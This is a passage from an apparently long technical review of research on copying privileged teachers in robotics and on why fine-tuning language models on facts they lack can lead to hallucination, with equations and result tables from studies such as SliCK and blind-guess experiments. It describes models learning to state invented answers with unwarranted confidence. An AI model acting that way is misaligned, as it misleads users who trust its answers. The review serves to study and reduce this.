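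The entry came second, with 0.947 out of 1 overall. The winners, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies*), scored 0.967 with the much larger π0.5 model. They also shortened pauses, revised the demonstrated movements and added corrections from states where their policy had failed. Kim and Choi (2026, *Task-Specialized Language-Conditioned Models for Fine-Grained Robotic Manipulation*) came third after filtering the demonstrated grasps and adding expert corrections of failed insertions. Three quite different models did well with repaired demonstrations, but none of the entries separates the effect of the repairs from that of the teams' other changes.

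Zhang, Liu and colleagues found every fault by hand. A measure in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), a paper on choosing which information to collect before making a prediction, might help automate part of this. For each observation, it finds the most similar observations in the data and checks how often the teacher took the same action. From this it estimates the highest rate at which any learner could agree with the teacher, which would be 1/3 at the poisoned doors. This could reveal pauses and inconsistent corrections, but not narrow margins, because a teacher can be consistent and still leave little room for error.

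### When a privileged teacher is worth copying

Changing the teacher is worthwhile only if copying a privileged teacher works better than training the learner directly by reinforcement learning. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) find in *To Distill or Decide?* that this depends largely on how random the environment is. They study only tasks where the learner can usually work out the state from what it sees and doesn't need to explore deliberately.

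In their mathematical model, each observation identifies the true state with probability at least $1-\delta$ and may otherwise be misleading. Suppose first that the environment is deterministic, so that the current state and action fix the next state. Evidence then accumulates. Once the learner has worked out where it is, it can follow its own movements from there, and later observations confirm the result. For a learner that remembers the last $L$ observations and trains by a method similar to DAgger, Song and colleagues prove that

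$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi)\le O(\delta)+2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ is the number of states, and the total reward is at most 1. The first term is a constant multiple of $\delta$ and comes mostly from the first few steps, when the learner has seen little. The second shrinks quickly with memory if $\delta$ is small. At $\delta=0.01$, each extra observation cuts it by about 72%.

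Random dynamics keep adding uncertainty about the state. In the extreme case, the environment picks a new state at random at every step, so past observations don't help the learner identify the current one. The learner then misreads the state with a probability of about $\delta$ per step, or about once in 100 steps at $\delta=0.01$. If the teacher has a different action for every state, the learner cannot reproduce its behaviour. Reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected reward given what the learner can see, so it doesn't need to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. In this extreme case, each step is a separate and fairly easy problem for it.

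Song and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid that learned to move from camera images. Without added randomness, DAgger with a privileged teacher performed best on all three and trained faster than reinforcement learning. As they added more random noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning did better relative to DAgger. Giving the learner more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

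They also varied the length of the tasks from 50 to 450 steps. Behaviour cloning fell further behind the teacher as tasks grew longer, and so did DAgger, though by less. Foster and colleagues had found that the gap grew little with length on similar tasks when the learner could express the demonstrator's policy. The contrast suggests that errors accumulated because of the missing information rather than a shortage of recordings.

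Song and colleagues fixed the motor noise in the learner's environment at a standard deviation of 0.2 and compared teachers trained with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Some teachers trained with more noise than the learner faced produced better learners than the teacher trained with the same noise. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

A doorway illustrates the likely reason. A robot with perfect motors can go through anywhere between the posts, so its teacher may aim close to the left post from one position and close to the right post from another nearby. If the motors are unreliable, the teacher does better by aiming for the middle every time. A learner that cannot tell the two positions apart can then copy the same action in both, and a small error won't make it hit a post. In this way, motor noise can bring a teacher closer to meeting both conditions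 in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* without anyone having to identify the teacher's faults. In the experiments, teachers whose actions the learner could predict more accurately also tended to produce better learners.

Too much noise can have the opposite effect, because there may be no safe action left and the teacher may behave quite differently in similar states. The benefit also depended on noise in the learner's environment. When Song and colleagues removed the motor noise, the best teacher to copy was the one trained without noise.

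## Why training on facts a model lacks could teach it to guess

Developers can restrict what a robot's teacher sees in a simulator, but they have less control when a person writes example answers for a chatbot, because the writer cannot tell which facts the model already has. For example, the writer might look up the year a village school opened, which the model never learned. Several researchers have argued that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such answers teaches a model to answer even when it has no basis for its answer.

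### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, treats the demonstrator's extra knowledge as hidden information $h$. For a prompt $x$, the best imitation gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x).$$

The same averaging makes a robot walk into an obstacle it cannot detect. Gao points out that drawing an answer from this sum is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, according to the probability the model assigns it, and then answering like a person who has observed that value. When asked what year the village school opened, a model that gives 1887 a probability of 4% will write "It opened in 1887" in 4% of its answers and name other years in the rest, always as confidently as someone who had looked it up. Later sentences may then build on the invented year, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and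 colleagues describe.

A speaker is calibrated if 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. The model's 4% may be perfectly calibrated, but the user sees only the sentence, which sounds certain.

A model can also learn to ask too few clarifying questions if it copies a person who has better common sense and so rarely needs to ask. Gao worries most that the model will guess without giving any sign of it, as it would if developers tried to put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt but forgot something.

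In another of Gao's examples, the demonstrator and the model have the same information but differ in skill. Both have to do sums, either mentally or with a calculator. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and using the calculator always gives the right answer but deducts 0.1 points. The demonstrator gets 98% of the sums right mentally, and the model gets 60%. The demonstrator averages 0.98 points without the calculator and 0.9 with it, so never uses it. A model that copies this choice averages 0.6 points, when it could have averaged 0.9 with the calculator. If the demonstrator were worse at arithmetic than the model, the model would use the calculator too often.

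Gao sees reinforcement learning as a partial remedy, since a model that is too confident, or not confident enough, gets less reward. But the model may learn to exploit a badly designed reward. Developers often limit this with a penalty on the KL divergence from the imitating model, but it penalizes changes in confidence as heavily as any other change. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that falls lightly on corrections to confidence and heavily on all other changes.

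### Questions that a model answers from memory

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about factual questions in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman describes a pretrained model as containing a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. Training on a question about the genre of Star Wars teaches the model to answer from the graph if the graph already links Star Wars to science fiction. But if the graph contains nothing about the spin-off film *Solo*, training the model to name the Han Solo film teaches it to produce a title whether or not the graph contains one.

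OpenAI (2022) had already listed this problem among ChatGPT's limitations at launch, explaining that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows. The obvious fix, training the model to be more cautious, made it decline questions that it could answer.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, works through Schulman's argument in more detail and limits it to questions that a model has to answer from memory. Summarising a supplied text or making up a story requires few stored facts. If the model has the fact needed to answer a question, SFT trains it to report that fact, as intended. If it lacks the fact, it may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may learn the habit of making up answers and carry it over to other questions, which is what Goldberg means by saying that supervised training "teaches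 the model to lie".

Goldberg goes too far in saying that the argument provably holds and that developers must therefore use reinforcement learning. Whether a model memorises an answer or picks up a general habit depends on how neural networks generalise, and the note contains no proof about that. The conclusion also depends on nobody knowing what the model knows, but developers can get a fair idea by questioning the model before they train it.

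Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, following the recipe of a model called Alpaca, would hallucinate more often. Goldberg added that they may learn to decline questions they could have answered, because the larger model declined them.

Some readers were sceptical in the comments under Goldberg's note. One cites tests of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in which models with SFT alone hallucinated less than both the base models and models that also had reinforcement learning. Another replies that SFT beat reinforcement learning only at the largest model size. But those tests counted details that a model invented when summarising or drawing on a supplied text, while the argument is about answers from memory.

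A second, stronger objection is that fine-tuning may store the new fact just as pretraining would have, if it changes all of the model's weights. The model would then have grounds for its answer. In Goldberg's terms, it would memorise the fact instead of learning to make things up.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a hypothesis that they could test. They call a question unfamiliar if the base model does badly on it before fine-tuning. Let $D_{\text{unf}}$ be the set of unfamiliar training examples, where example $i$ has a training signal $s_i$, such as a written answer. Without knowing any of the answers, the model can still lower its total loss on these examples by responding to all of them with the same distribution,

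$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P,s_i).$$

Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" because $P$ does not depend on the question. They propose that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

A model that must guess blindly on unfamiliar questions minimizes the SFT loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. The proof is the same as for a robot that averages its teacher's actions over situations it cannot tell apart, with all the unfamiliar questions taking the place of those situations.

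Suppose 50 training questions ask when little-known schools opened, and the answers are 50 different years. A model that gives each year a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9 per question. If it moves half of its probability to "I don't know", each year is left with 1% and the loss rises to 4.6. Any probability the model moves from these years to "I don't know" raises its loss, because the people who wrote the training answers looked up every one and never wrote "I don't know".

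The comparison with the robot is not exact, because questions about two different schools are different texts. With enough training, a large model could memorise both years and bring its loss close to zero. Blind guessing is easier to learn, but the mathematics doesn't prevent the model from going on to memorise the years.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, several times, changing only how they labelled the unfamiliar questions.

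The first test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model, after seeing a few examples, assigned the right letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training questions were unfamiliar. In one run, the answers to both kinds of question were spread evenly across A to D. In the other, half the answers to the unfamiliar questions were B and half were C.

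Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. A model that had only learned how common each letter was overall would have given A and D 12.5% each, because they were still normal answers to familiar questions. The second model therefore seems to have learned a default specifically for questions it could not answer.

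The second test used TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models:

- The first trained on the true answer to every question. The less familiar a test question was, the more often this model gave a wrong answer.
- The second trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and on true answers for the rest. It mostly answered familiar questions correctly and increasingly said "I don't know" as they became less familiar.
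- The third trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on questions picked at random. Its behaviour did not depend on how familiar the question was.

The third model serves as a control. If the second model had simply learned to abstain more often, the third should have behaved the same way. The labels produced useful abstention only when they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge. The result also weakens Goldberg's claim that avoiding made-up answers requires reinforcement learning, since SFT alone taught the second model when to abstain.

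These are small tests on a single model from 2023, and "unfamiliar" is a looser category than "unknown", since it includes trivia questions that the base model got right in up to five of twelve attempts. Kang and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. That may make memorising harder, so the results don't resolve the objection about training all the weights.

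### What a wrong answer costs

According to The Decoder, Schulman's remedy was to use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model how to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg adds that the reward should be high for a correct answer, fairly low for abstention and strongly negative for a wrong answer. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so some SFT has to come first.

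Kang and colleagues followed this order. They started with models that had been trained with SFT to abstain on about half of MMLU questions, by choosing an extra option E, and on 40% of TriviaQA questions. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining was −3 in one run and 0 in the other.

A random guess among four options earns, on average,

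$$\tfrac14(2)+\tfrac34(-3)=-1.75.$$

This score is between −3 and 0, so the model should guess if abstaining scores −3 and abstain if abstaining scores 0. On both datasets, as questions became less familiar, the models trained with the −3 penalty increasingly guessed, while those trained without a penalty for abstaining increasingly abstained.

The same calculation applies to questions the model partly knows. If it has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward for answering is $2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$. If abstaining scores 0, the model should therefore answer only if $p$ is above 0.6. If abstaining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer, the model should always answer, even with a 1% chance of being right. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach guessing, as SFT can, if "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

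### Reward models and longer answers

Deciding what to reward is harder for long answers, because most contain both true and false statements. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that predicts how good an answer is. But a reward model can also lack facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. The models learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and as wrong when all of them were wrong answers.

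If a reward model built on Llama 2 7B is trained on answers from GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model, its training data will include many true facts that Llama 2 7B lacks. These unfamiliar statements have high rewards, so the reward model learns to reward claims it cannot check. If the answers come from Llama 2 7B instead, the statements on unfamiliar subjects are mostly false, so the reward model learns to give such statements low rewards.

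Kang and colleagues compared the two on short biographies and on plots of books and films. FActScore, an automatic checker, split 10,000 training answers for each reward model into single facts and gave 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The table shows the average share of true facts in the final models' answers.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
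| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's answers | 64% | 80% |

The two models with reinforcement learning stated about the same number of true facts, so the second did better by stating fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model in the last row said only that it was a series of short films with puppets, and at least the detail about puppets is correct.

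The improvement fits the blind-guess hypothesis, but familiarity with the style of the text may also explain part of it. The better reward model had trained on text by Llama 2 7B, and it scored text by the same model during reinforcement learning.

### Predictions and open questions

If the argument is right, fine-tuning on unknown facts should make a model guess at more of the questions it never knew the answers to, and most of those guesses will be false. They should resemble the training answers in form and frequency. The effect should also shrink if developers remove the unknown facts or change their labels. The argument doesn't explain why a model would lose answers it used to give. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute that loss mainly to damaged memory.

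A model may also guess before any fine-tuning. Gao regards a base model as a behaviour clone of everyone who wrote its training text, and most of them knew things that the model doesn't. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that calibrated language models must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain kinds of facts. Researchers who blame fine-tuning therefore have to show that the model guesses more after it than before.

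A model doesn't always fall back on the average answer when it lacks a fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. For a new person's university, the average answer would follow how often each university appeared in the data. The models instead made confident wrong predictions about new people, though with less confidence than for people they had seen. This began when the models started to learn facts about individuals. Every person in the training data was learnable, so training probably did little to make the models develop a separate default for unfamiliar people.

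Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar questions. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) provides some evidence by training models that answer questions about videos on questions for which the video gives clues but no certain answer. The models learned to refuse such questions when the training answers were refusals and to guess when they were guesses. After training on just 147 guesses, one model also guessed on 73.7% of 300 new questions about which action would come next, most of which it had refused before. About a third of its guesses were right, so always abstaining when unsure would have lost useful answers.

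The largest open question is whether a model can detect its own ignorance. In the trivia test, the second model must have had some signal that separated familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. It may only have learned to spot obscure subjects from the wording. That would be a more refined version of a rule such as "never answer questions about people", which Goldberg considers a very weak substitute for knowing when to abstain. Another possibility is that the model gives a default answer unless a recalled fact outweighs it. The model would then need no separate judgement about what it knows.

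Some evidence suggests that models can learn such a judgement. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kadavath and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and its statements remained moderately well calibrated on questions unlike those in training. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism that tracks whether a model knows of a person or thing and appears to work separately from the retrieval of facts about it. If the two are separate, a model could recognise the name of a village and judge from this that it has the answer, but still lack the year the school opened.

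This problem is likely to arise with recent events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a finding by Amayuelas and colleagues that models fail to hedge about events close to the end of their training data. The people and places in such events are often well known, even when the model has no record of what happened.

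## Experiments that fine-tune models on unknown facts

To test whether unknown facts teach a model to make things up, researchers have to find out which facts it had before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and most later experiments build on theirs. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a set of questions about single facts from the public database Wikidata, such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

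### Four levels of knowledge

A base model's answer to a question may depend on the examples that precede the question in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked each question after ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the facts into four levels of knowledge, a scheme they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

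| Level | The model's answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Most likely answer is right for all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer is right for some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer is never right, but some random ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? |

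About a third of the facts were unknown. The "unknown" label seems accurate, because models fine-tuned on any one of the four levels got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. In a manual check of 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference.

### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

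Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied only the share of unknown facts, from none to all. The people, places and answers in the training questions did not appear in the test questions, so a model could not learn test answers during fine-tuning. They trained all of the model's weights for 50 passes over the data. By then it had memorised every training answer, a point they call convergence. They also recorded results at early stopping, the point of highest accuracy on a separate set of questions, which came after five to ten passes.

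Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. The drop could have come from having fewer known facts, because the training sets were of fixed size and each unknown fact took the place of a known one. The researchers therefore deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained on what was left. This made almost no difference at early stopping, but at convergence the models trained without the unknown facts did clearly better, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts in the original set.

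The difference comes from how fast the model learns each kind of fact. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known training examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Further training mostly added unknown facts, and test accuracy fell as it did so. A simple regression summarises the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

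Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. It gives 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown examples too. The measured accuracies were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence, so the formula is about 2.4 points too low at both stages but gives a drop of about the right size.

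The regression can't separate the effect of learning unknown facts from the effect of long training, since the two happen together. But models trained on sets without unknown facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so long training alone was not enough to cause the damage.

Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues held out seven such kinds, including "Who founded…?", and fitted the same formula to accuracy on those. The coefficients were 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, less than half as large as before. Training on unknown facts about where places are can therefore make a model worse at naming the founder of a company.

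### Half-known facts make the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the best-known facts make the best training data by training on one level at a time, again with 6,142 examples. The table gives test accuracy, with a separate column for test questions whose answers the base model knew best.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, convergence | Highly known questions, convergence |
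| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The overall figures look low because a third of the test questions were also unknown to the model. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results, mainly because it helped with other maybe-known facts. Practice at retrieving some facts it only partly knows seems to help the model retrieve others. At early stopping, the model trained on maybe-known facts got 69.9% of maybe-known test questions right, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on highly known facts.

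The last column shows the most serious damage. The model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly at early stopping. By convergence it got nearly half of them wrong, although before fine-tuning its most likely answer had been right every time.

These hallucinations are wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Schulman and Goldberg predicted more guessing at questions it never could answer. This experiment can't detect extra guessing, because the models answered every question, and a question about an unknown fact scores zero however the model arrives at its answer. Test accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for lost answers, but as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether the model has lost a fact or still stores it and says something else.

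In one further run, they let the model abstain by replacing the answers to the unknown questions in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". At early stopping, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the original answers. The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about one in six of the correct ones. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% at convergence, so the model no longer deteriorated with long training.

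### When one kind of fact is entirely new

In those training sets, unknown facts were spread over all twelve kinds of question. Real training data may be less even. A company might combine general questions, most of which the model can answer, with thousands of new questions about the company's own products. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject.

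They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 2,000 of these people by further pretraining it on their biographies. They used half of the 2,000 for known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned a baseline model on known facts of all four kinds, and four other models on the same mix with one kind replaced entirely by facts about unknown people.

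For the replaced kind, average test accuracy fell from 54% to 25%. For example, when all the birth years in training were new, the model forgot or garbled birth years it had learned earlier. Accuracy on the other three kinds hardly changed (54% to 52.5%), probably because training still included known facts of those kinds. On real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 20% to 16%.

Dang and colleagues next replaced only some of the known facts for one kind of question with unknown ones, starting at 5%. When they kept the remaining known facts of that kind in the training set, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped steeply only once unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. The overall share of unknown facts seems to matter less than whether the training set includes some known facts for each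 kind of question. Part of the effect may be because removing the known facts also left fewer examples of that kind of question.

The same thing happened with questions that need a step of reasoning, such as whether two people studied in the same field. Dang and colleagues replaced the people in one of twelve such tasks at a time with unknown people. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 70% to 39%, averaged over the twelve. Accuracy also fell by 17% on questions that used nearly the same words to ask something different, but by only 7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. A general habit of making things up would not obviously depend on wording like this.

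The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it produced an answer. A training penalty that held attention close to its earlier state reduced the damage, as did ending the training with known facts. When all the earlier facts were unknown, a final set of known facts making up 20% of the data brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts with the unknown ones worked less well.

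### Does the harm need long training?

On PaLM 2-S, unknown facts were nearly harmless until the model had gone over them many times. Developers rarely make 50 passes, but Dang and colleagues' results suggest that other models can be harmed much sooner. On the replaced kind of fact, their model lost about half of its accuracy whether it trained for one pass or twenty. Larger models lost more. After a single pass, accuracy fell by 81% in an 8-billion-parameter model and by 74% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

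The researchers' invented facts may be unusually easy to lose, because the model had learned them only shortly before, some from as few as five versions of a biography. When they repeated the experiment with real facts from EntityQuestions, the loss was smaller but still substantial, at 37%.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct replication in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They sorted EntityQuestions facts into five levels by how often a base model completed them correctly, and fine-tuned five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each for one pass over the training data. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy, averaged over test facts from all five levels.

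| Training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never completed correctly | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Correct 25% to 50% of the time | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| Correct more than 75% of the time | 54.0% | 55.2% |

With 1,920 examples, half-known facts worked best and unknown facts worst, as with PaLM 2-S. Llama 3 70B gave the same ranking, with 55% for half-known facts and 41% for unknown ones. Adding more unknown facts here lowered accuracy by ten points within a single pass.

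The column for 240 examples is a partial null result, since training on unknown facts did no worse than training on the best-known ones. Perhaps a model learns little from 240 questions beyond the format of the answers, which it can learn from any facts. If so, a developer with a small training set might gain little from checking which facts the model knows.

Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's existing knowledge even before the model has learned those facts. They fine-tuned their small models on biographies of new people, and accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when the models had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing original biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the models recover later but did not prevent the early collapse. The new facts caused the loss, since fine-tuning on a subset of the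 original people did not produce it.

This contradicts the finding that PaLM 2-S got worse only as it learned the unknown facts. But Zucchet and colleagues' models had about 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies, so they are weak evidence about what a large model does in its first few hundred steps. The results also cast some doubt on the attention explanation, because attention in these models stayed stable while the old facts disappeared, and a toy network without attention reproduced the main pattern.

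### Adding facts on purpose

Many developers fine-tune a model because they want it to learn something new. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tried to add between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot. Like Kang and colleagues, they trained with LoRA, making ten passes over the data.

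The model learned the new facts almost perfectly, recalling 98% even when trained on 3,000 of them. The researchers asked it 21,036 questions before and after training to see what else had changed. After training on ten facts, it never correctly answered 409 of the 2,732 questions it had always answered correctly before. Training on 100 facts caused 314 such losses, so the harm did not grow steadily with the number of unknown facts as it had on PaLM 2-S. With only ten training examples, the model had started repeating a few answers. It answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, whereas the original model gave its most common answer 661 times.

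This experiment can also detect extra guessing, because the original model declined to answer 15% of the questions. After training on a single unknown fact, it declined 3.6%, and after training on ten, it declined none. This seems to fit what Schulman and Goldberg predicted, but refusals also disappeared when the training set consisted of one unknown fact and ten highly known ones. Every training example contained an answer rather than a refusal, which may be enough to teach a model never to refuse. Pletenev and colleagues report no run with known facts alone, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

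A model may also learn a fact by fine-tuning without being able to use it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reached 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

### Commercial models and longer answers

There is little evidence on frontier models, and it is old. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach facts from recent news to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Gemini 1.5 models. The three OpenAI models memorised all 50 training answers within 30 passes through the data. When the researchers reworded the questions, GPT-4o mini still got 98% right, but GPT-4o got only 56%. The Gemini models hardly learned the answers.

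The researchers also changed the date in each question to one in the future, so that the right response was to decline. One model had learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game in September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, and it gave the same figure for September 2030. The OpenAI models correctly declined in 4% to 10% of cases. The Gemini models did so in 2%, even though they had not memorised much, so memorised facts may not explain the low scores. The prompt for the news questions required an answer of a few words, which may have discouraged all the models from declining.

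*FineTuneBench* doesn't measure whether the models lost facts they had before fine-tuning, so the main result from PaLM 2-S remains untested on commercial models. The largest models in the other experiments are the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Kaplan and colleagues reused the SliCK levels in 2026, again on questions with short answers.

Short answers are easy to mark, but chatbots mostly write longer ones, and a single long training example may mix dozens of known and unknown claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites two studies, one on long-form writing and one on individual claims in instruction data, that also found more hallucinations after training on unknown facts. SliCK is harder to apply to long answers because someone has to split each answer into claims and decide whether the model could have produced each one.

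## Learned guessing or damaged memory

Models trained on facts that are new to them get more questions wrong, but experiments haven't yet established why. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. One is Schulman and Goldberg's argument that the model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact, because every training question comes with an answer. Another is that the model has run out of room, so new facts push out old ones. Kaplan and colleagues favour interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things even when there is room for both.

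Developers can address a guessing habit by changing the training answers, for example to "I don't know" for facts the model lacks. If the cause is interference, they need to protect the model's memory while it learns.

### Protecting old facts during training

Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other facts it had recalled reliably before training. Test accuracy peaked at 93% after one or two training passes, when the model had learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without unknown facts in the training set, accuracy stayed high.

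They also tried training only the attention weights or only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training | New facts learned | Known test facts still right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
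| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights avoided most of the loss, but the model learned almost no new facts. That suits a developer who wants to teach only a format or a style. According to an appendix to the paper, updating all the attention weights is not enough, and training must be limited to one part of them. The measurements for this model contradict that, so the advice may apply only to larger models or be a mistake.

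Self-distillation protected old facts while the model learned new ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and used the copy as a teacher during the rest of training. This teacher gets no extra context. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p_{\text{old}}^{(\tau)}\,\|\,p^{(\tau)}\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the saved copy's next-token probabilities and the model's, and $\lambda=1$ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau=0.5$ squares all the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the likeliest tokens count most.

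The model can learn new facts despite the penalty, even though the saved copy gives their answers low probabilities. Suppose that $\tau=1$ and the copy gives a new one-token answer a probability of 2%. The loss is then lowest when the model averages the copy's probabilities with a distribution that puts all the probability on the new answer. The new answer gets 51% and becomes the model's first choice, while every other answer keeps half of its old probability.

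Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended with about 85% accuracy on known test facts after standard training and about 95% after self-distillation. Facts that a model only partly knew were easier to damage. The small model's accuracy on these fell from 64% to 43% with standard training and to 58% with self-distillation.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried the remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts ended at 79.5% with standard training, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The paper reports a 7.4-point drop with standard training, but measures it from the highest score in any run. The drop from the model's score before training was 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. Self-distillation led to about 13 more correct answers than standard training, and it did not make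 the model's responses to instructions worse.

### A million invented places

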